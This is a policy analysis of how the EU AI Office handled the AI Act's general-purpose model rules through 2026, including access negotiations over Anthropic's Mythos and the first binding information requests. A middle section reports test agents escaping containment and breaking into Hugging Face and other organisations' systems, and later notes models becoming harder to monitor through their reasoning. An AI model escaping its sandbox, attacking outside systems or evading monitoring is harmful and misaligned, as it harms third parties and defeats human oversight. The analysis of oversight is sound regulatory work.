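In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission promised a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach", as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Companies that released new models were to work informally with the AI Office's technical staff, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*.

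The Commission published two versions of its promise to signatories that didn't implement the whole Code at once. In its FAQ on signing, it said it would "not necessarily" treat this as a breach. In its questions and answers on the final Code, it dropped that qualifier for the first year, saying the AI Office would not consider these companies to have broken their commitments and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". DLA Piper's broader reading of the promise therefore matches the Commission's own words.

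A company could quote the stronger version of the promise if the Commission objected to the framework it had in October 2025. The company would have more trouble using the promise to defend its June 2026 framework, because the promise covers companies that fall short "immediately after signing", and most of the large developers had signed by August 2025.

The FAQ gives the cybersecurity measures in Commitment 6 as an example of why signatories might need time. A company may have to rebuild parts of its computer systems to protect a model from theft. But the leniency covered every commitment, even though deciding what "significant help" means takes much less time and the Code allows only four weeks from notification to confirm a framework.

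The Commission also gave a commercial reason for working closely with signatories, which was to let them keep releasing models in the EU without delays. The Office was therefore unlikely to delay a release over a vague tier in that first year. It offered to help companies find ways to comply fully, which for a vague framework would have meant explaining what was wrong with it.

### The Signatory Taskforce

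The Signatory Taskforce first met on 30 January 2026, six months after the duties began. *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) describes its aim as helping companies prepare for enforcement. Most signatories joined. The Taskforce has to meet only once a year, but it had met four times by mid-July. Members can comment on guidance that the AI Office is preparing, and the European Commission publishes the Taskforce's rules of procedure and member list in a document called the Vademecum.

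The Taskforce has no evident role in judging individual frameworks, and it can't change the Code. Meta isn't a member because it didn't sign the Code. The Taskforce is a poor place to discuss one company's unpublished thresholds because that company's competitors take part. If the AI Office commented on such details, it presumably did so in private.

On 27 March, members discussed harmful manipulation and forecasts of when models will reach higher risk tiers. Companies needed help with manipulation in particular, because even OpenAI and METR had not defined tiers for it. The AI Office doesn't appear to have published guidance on either subject since.

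### What a shared forecast does to a framework

Companies may base the timelines in their frameworks on a joint forecast. Making one could force a company to be more precise, because the participants have to agree on what to forecast. The fictional Company B could propose its Tier 3, which has a fixed test, but Company A could propose only "significant help", and the others would ask what that meant.

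The result could also be less precise than what a careful company would have written alone. If the companies can't agree on a test, they may settle for a loose description such as "AI substantially helps attackers". Each can then put a date in its framework, but the date will be for an event that isn't one of its own tiers.

A forecast for the industry also differs from a forecast for one company. Suppose five developers each have an independent 20 percent chance of reaching a certain cyber tier by the end of 2027. The chance that at least one of them reaches it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. A developer that copied the 67 percent into its own framework would overstate its chance more than threefold. The real gap would probably be smaller, because developers use similar methods and tend to advance together.

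The AI Office can accept a shared forecast as evidence, but it should ask each company to apply the forecast to its own tiers and models.

### A remark about competitors

The Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July, produced the closest thing to public guidance on how to word frameworks. The meeting addressed marginal-risk clauses, which let a company change its approach to safety if competitors release more capable but possibly unsafe models. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office wanted companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

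An examiner could use this remark to question a clause that lets a company consider competitors' risks in every release decision. But the remark is rather vague, since "exceptional" could mean one careless competitor or a whole industry that has abandoned its safeguards. It also seems to imply that a framework may contain such a clause, although Measure 4.2 includes no such exception.

It is also unclear what the clauses cover. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, a second account of the meeting, describes them as applying to a company that makes its models more capable in response to competitors. Removing a filter is a different decision from training a stronger model, and a framework should specify which the clause allows.

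The AI Office also explained how usage data from released models can add to pre-release tests. For example, a company might find in its own usage records that criminals get a lot of help from a model well below its cyber tier.

### Anthropic's model and OpenAI's offer

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers found them. It called this programme Project Glasswing. Most participants were American companies such as Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026). The British government's AI Security Institute could also test the model, but no EU body could.

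On 17 April, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier pointed out that Anthropic had committed to follow the Code. He said this included assessing risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (Mobile World Live, *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission*, 2026). This claim is broad because the Act's duties depend on a model reaching the EU market. The claim is more convincing for frameworks, which also have to suit a company's planned models.

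The European Parliament's internal market committee held a hearing on the subject on 6 May. Anthropic didn't attend, reportedly because it was invited at short notice. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that AI Office director Lucilla Sioli told the committee that talks with Anthropic had not produced access. She also said the Office's analysis had found significant capabilities in the model. Without access, the Office must have based that analysis on something other than its own tests.

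OpenAI then made the Commission an unsolicited offer of access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model that can find and exploit security flaws. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who leads OpenAI's work with governments, made the offer in writing and said it was meant to help defend Europe's institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure.

Regnier welcomed the offer on 11 May and contrasted it with the "four to five meetings" the Commission had held with Anthropic, which had not reached the point of discussing possible access in public. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Regnier avoided a journalist's question about whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos. Schaefer, however, reports that the Commission had tried for weeks to get access. Without a published request, it is hard to tell whether Anthropic refused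 one or the Commission never made one.

Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access* (2026) reports that nobody had yet decided whether the AI Office, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA or the Commission's digital department would get access to OpenAI's model. Schaefer wrote a day later that OpenAI was already sharing the model with the AI Office, but Regnier had spoken only of an intention.

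Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco, and one person familiar with the plans said that EU access to Mythos would probably need the US government's approval (Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*). On the last weekend of May, Anthropic told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

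Anthropic had still only offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* (Foo, 2026) quotes the Commission on 1 June as welcoming progress on "potential future access". In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Pisonero Hernández says the two sides had yet to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure.

ENISA had no confirmed access until September, when the Commission announced that the agency was testing Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) attributes the delay to negotiations over the type and scope of access, and to American restrictions on foreign users. ENISA did not get the latest version, Mythos 5.1. By then the agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude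 Mythos 5* (2026).

Even successful talks might have done little to help the AI Office judge Anthropic's framework, because Project Glasswing was for finding and repairing software flaws. To check a cyber tier, an examiner would need to know how the company tested the model, which score it chose in advance and what the model could do without its filters.

### What the Commission couldn't compel

Until 2 August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI would not have risked a fine by refusing to answer the Commission's questions, add safeguards or let it test a model. They would not have risked one even by withholding the documents they had promised under the Code.

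Schaefer notes that the Commission had not used its power to designate a model as posing systemic risk. Designating Mythos would have made little difference to the talks. It would have confirmed that the Article 55 duties applied once the model was on the EU market, but it would not have given the AI Office a right to test the model.

Officials repeatedly mentioned the coming enforcement powers. Sioli listed them for MEPs at the May hearing, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Regnier said that from August the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed. Anthropic made its offer about two months before the deadline, so the prospect of enforcement may have contributed, but so may the political pressure.

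### What is on record about the frameworks

| Question | Public information |
|---|---|
| How would the AI Office treat incomplete compliance? | Two Commission texts, one more lenient than the other |
| What did the Taskforce discuss? | Topics and short summaries |
| Did Anthropic and OpenAI offer access to models? | Yes, but the full terms are not public |
| How many frameworks did the AI Office receive? | No figure found |
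| What did it tell companies about their frameworks? | A general remark on marginal-risk clauses, but no known comment on one company's text |
| Did a company revise its framework after comments? | No known case |

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI changed their documents during the year. Conversations with the AI Office could have prompted any of these changes, though Anthropic's published reasons for dropping its pledge suggest that change had another cause.

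The best sign that private talks produced useful information came later, when Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen explained why some developers had not received the first binding requests. She said the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them in recent months, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). She didn't name the developers or say whether the talks covered risk tiers or only matters such as cybersecurity.

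### Preparation, or dependence on goodwill

The argument for a year of informal exchanges is that both sides were new to the work. Companies could ask what the Code meant without admitting an infringement, and the Office could learn how they tested their models before it had to write precise legal requests. If Virkkunen is right, the talks also spared some developers a formal request. Sioli later described the EU's action plan on cybersecurity and AI as a blueprint for organising access to models (IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*), so the Commission was at least trying to make access less improvised.

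The delay over Mythos may also have done less harm than many feared. Hans de Vries of ENISA told the May hearing that models like it were not "security's doomsday", although he expected a painful few years. By June, Reuters was reporting that the early fears about Mythos appeared overstated.

Critics objected that companies could choose what to show and when. Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, said Europe couldn't depend on private companies or foreign decisions to understand its own weaknesses. Markéta Gregorová, another member, wanted the EU to use its market and regulatory power to get access to Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*.

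Britain's AI Security Institute got access to Mythos through voluntary cooperation, which complicates this criticism. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Schaefer, said the institute had "a proven track record" while the AI Office was still "an unknown quantity". A regulator that tests models well and keeps them secure may therefore get more from voluntary cooperation. But such cooperation has limits even for the institute, which didn't get access to Mythos 5.1 either.

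The critics have a stronger case on frameworks than on access. OpenAI had something to gain from offering a model that could help defend European infrastructure, but Company A would gain nothing by helping the AI Office discover that the company had never defined "significant help". The Commission could answer part of the criticism without revealing any company's secrets by publishing how many frameworks it received in the first year, how many it questioned in writing and how many companies then changed their text.

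## The July 2026 incidents and the first binding requests for information

On 24 August 2026, about three weeks after its enforcement powers began, the Commission sent its first binding requests for information to about ten developers of the most advanced AI models. It asked how they protect, test and monitor those models. That summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The Commission sent the two companies further questions in November. By the start of December, it had not published a finding on whether any company's framework was adequate.

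### Tests that reached outside systems

In mid-July, AI agents running on two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Boursorama (2026). ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese report, puts the number of agents at more than 700. Another, DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, adds that they stole data and passwords. DN argues that the agents were pursuing a goal people had set and that the engineers had not built strong enough barriers around them, and it objects to accounts that treat the agents as rebels.

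On 30 July, Anthropic announced that three of its models had got into the systems of three organisations without permission, also during tests.

Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen also mentioned similar incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations when she addressed the scientific panel on 9 October, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The targets included European, Australian and American websites.

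The incidents involved loss of control and cyber offence, two of the four risks for which every signatory must have tiers. Company A's and Company B's clauses cover only release, so they would not have applied to a model that attacked another company while it was still being tested.

### What the Commission knew

Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of the incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to The Indian Express. The companies were to send more information, and the officials would then see whether they needed to follow up more formally.

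Virkkunen was less satisfied when she met Portuguese journalists on 9 November. She confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but said the Commission did not have a complete picture and had sometimes learned of cases from the press. The accounts are compatible because the officials were talking about the first two disclosures, while Virkkunen was talking about several months of incidents at several companies.

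She also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This weakens the Code's reporting deadlines, which start when a company becomes aware of its model's role in an incident. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the company then has five days to send a first report. A company that monitors its agents badly may learn of a breach two months late and still meet the deadline. The AI Office would have a better case against such a company under Measure 9.1, which concerns how signatories look for serious incidents. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI and Anthropic reported on time, because neither the reports nor their dates are public.

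### The date of the requests and the number of recipients

The 24 August date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. A law firm's account on Mondaq gives 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had already confirmed the requests by 26 August. 29 August was a Saturday, and Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, which may explain the mistake.

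Accounts also differ on how many companies received which questions. Mondaq and Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices* (2026) use "more than 30" for the copyright requests alone. The Commission's spokesman used it for all recipients, telling Borak that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. Virkkunen later said, as quoted by TVN24, that about 10 companies received the safety questions and about 20 received those on copyright and training data. These add up to about 30, so "more than 30" almost certainly counts all recipients.

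The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received requests, but none had answered by the time it published its report. On 9 October, Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The news agency report *KI-Angriffe* (2026) named the two American companies the same day.

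It is unclear which questions the Chinese companies received. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed the Code, so any of them that received the safety questions would have to answer by describing its own measures. That would be an early test of what the Commission accepts as an alternative to the Code.

The copyright requests have little to do with frameworks. According to Mondaq, they went to companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission asked these companies for the summaries and for an explanation of how they comply with EU copyright rules. The condition about informal talks probably explains Virkkunen's remark that some developers avoided a request because of earlier talks. OpenAI and Anthropic still received the safety questions, although the Commission described itself as "in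 close contact" with both.

### A "simple" request that companies must answer

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. According to Mondaq, the amended AI Act has a similar request for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises.

Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, provides for only one kind of request, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with it. The August requests were therefore binding despite their title. But a company fined for ignoring one could argue that the title misled it, so the Commission would be wise to change the wording. This has not come up so far because, according to Virkkunen, all the companies replied.

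### What the safety questions test

The Commission has not published the requests, but Nemko Digital, summarising Euractiv, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describe their main subjects. This table matches those subjects to the Code only approximately, because the Commission sent the questions under the Act and may not have organised them by the Code's measures.

| Reported question | Closest part of the Code | What a good answer would contain |
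|---|---|---|
| How do you stop people or AI systems from stealing the model? | Measures 6.1 and 6.2, on security | The attackers the company expects, and the digital and physical protection it has in place |
| Do models run in environments they can't break out of? | Measure 6.2 for theft, Measure 5.1 for other harm | Results of attempts to break out, and what the company repaired afterwards |
| What access do outside evaluators get? | Appendix 3.5 before release, Measure 3.5 after it | Which versions they tested, for how long and with which safeguards switched off |
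| What did you do about their recommendations? | No specific measure. Measure 7.4 covers their reports, and Measure 4.2 the decision to go ahead | A list of recommendations, with the company's response to each |
| How do you monitor use after release? | Measure 3.5, on monitoring after release | What the company looks for, what it found and what it changed |

The second row lists two measures because a break-out can cause different kinds of harm. The Code's security measures protect a model's weights, including against a model that tries to copy itself to an outside server. An agent that attacks Hugging Face without taking its own weights hasn't stolen anything from its developer. The safeguards in Measure 5.1 are meant to prevent that kind of attack, and they apply throughout a model's life, not just after release.

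All five questions are mainly about practice. As far as is known, the Commission didn't ask what a tier means, why a company chose it or how large its safety margin is. Company A could describe excellent locks, three outside testers and daily monitoring without explaining what it means by "significant help". The full requests may go further. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions on Article 55, but he doesn't list them.

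The AI Office had good reasons to begin with what developers did in practice. It already had the signatories' frameworks, and the summer's incidents were failures of containment rather than the result of poorly drafted frameworks.

The answers can still help the Office judge those frameworks. If Company B reports fewer hours of outside testing than it promised in its framework, the Office has evidence of a breach. The question about recommendations could also show that a tier is vaguely defined. If an outside tester advised Company A to restrict its model to identified customers and the company refused, it would probably have to explain the refusal by arguing that the model's help to hackers wasn't "significant". The Office could then ask how the company knew.

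The Commission sent guidance on outside evaluation with the requests. This guidance may be the most detailed standard the AI Office has yet given developers, but it doesn't appear to be public. Publishing it would let researchers compare it with what companies do, and would make it harder for developers to claim later that they didn't know what the Office expected.

### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

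Lawyers quoted in the press dispute that the AI Act applies to the incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market, and the agents were being tested.

A Commission official answered that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico expects this broad reading to lead to the first court cases with the companies.

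The official's argument is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of placing a model on the market, because an agent that breaks into a company's servers has not been made available to that company. On the official's reading, a developer could place a model on the market by accident, without offering it to anyone.

The Commission has stronger arguments. The exclusion covers only the time before a model's release, so it doesn't help a developer whose model was already on sale in the EU when the test went wrong. Since the Commission counts all versions from one large training run as the same model, a test of a new version may also count as further work on a model already released. Article 55(1)(b) also covers risks that come from developing a model. These arguments are weakest for an entirely new model that the developer has never offered to anyone.

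The August questions largely avoid the dispute, because the Commission can ask how OpenAI secures and monitors the models it sells whether or not the Act covers the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission asked about the attack itself in November, and those questions are easier to contest.

### October reports and November questions

On 14 October, Virkkunen said in Dublin that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Euronews reported the same day that OpenAI and Anthropic were under investigation. According to Constantin's summary, the two companies had first handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office had judged the documents insufficient.

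That is the closest thing to a public judgment of a developer's documents, but it is weak evidence about frameworks. Constantin could not verify the report, and it isn't known which documents the companies supplied. The Office may only have wanted more detail about the attacks.

"Investigation" was also an imprecise term. In Dublin, Virkkunen listed the same subjects as the August requests, and on 9 November she told the Portuguese journalists that it was "also possible" to open investigations. She probably would not have said this if the Commission had already opened formal proceedings.

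By then the AI Office was analysing the replies to the August requests. On 6 November it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic the further questions that the scientific panel had contributed to. The Office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, and what effects they had in the EU.

It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to the spokesperson quoted by Uuk. This question may matter more for frameworks than any of the others, because developers partly rely on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The Code gives making that reasoning transparent as an example of a safeguard. If a company's framework relies on this method to detect loss of control, and the next model's written reasoning no longer shows what the model is doing, the framework becomes inadequate even though its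 text is the same. Measure 1.3 would then require the company to reassess it.

Nothing public suggests that Google DeepMind or Meta received similar questions, although Virkkunen had mentioned incidents at both. The Commission may have chosen the two most serious cases first. But if it wants a complete picture, it will need the same figures from every developer.

### The record at the start of December 2026

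| Step | Public record |
|---|---|
| Requests for information | Sent on 24 August to more than 30 companies, and on 6 November to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Replies | All companies answered the first requests. Nothing is known about answers to the second |
| Structured dialogue | None announced |
| Evaluation of a model under Article 92 | None announced |
| Measures requested, or commitments made binding | None announced |
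| Formal proceedings | None announced |
| Fine | None |
| Finding that a framework is adequate or inadequate | None |

Some of these steps, particularly a structured dialogue, could have taken place without an announcement. On 16 November, the AI Office described its enforcement work to the Advisory Forum, a body of companies, researchers and civil society groups that advises the Commission, but Uuk's summary of the meeting mentions no results. The cybersecurity agency ENISA tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 under a voluntary arrangement, and those tests don't count as an evaluation under Article 92.

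### Too slow, or beyond the law?

The Commission presents the requests as a normal first step. Virkkunen wrote in August that the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies comply, and a spokesman said in September that it was high time providers got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment. In October Virkkunen said competition was pushing companies to release products they had not tested enough. She suspected that some warnings about human extinction were marketing, but added that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market (cash.ch quotes both remarks). This last point is close to the rule in Measure 4.2 of the Code.

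The organisations behind the November open letter to EU leaders ask the Commission to follow its requests with the full range of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The organisations include the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, with support from two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell.

The critics have a good case on evaluations, since the AI Office can test a model to investigate a systemic risk without waiting for answers to a request. Agents that attack real companies would seem to justify such a test. The practical obstacle is that the Commission was still building secure places to run these tests in September. Removing a model from the market would be harder to justify at this stage, because the known attacks happened during tests and the Commission would have to show that milder measures weren't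 enough.

They could also complain about the timing of the November questions. The Commission's officials first spoke of a possible formal follow-up 14 weeks before it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been. It could have included that question in the August requests, since asking it required no analysis of earlier answers. The Commission can reply that both companies were already providing information, and that its cases against online platforms took longer to start.

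The main complaint from the other side is the lawyers' objection that the Act doesn't cover testing. Mätzler, who represents providers, says the Office was very cooperative before August and that the first request was less simple than its title suggests. No recipient appears to have objected publicly or gone to court. A company that received its request on 24 August had until 3 November to ask the General Court to annul it. OpenAI and Anthropic have until mid-January 2027 to do the same for the questions of 6 November.
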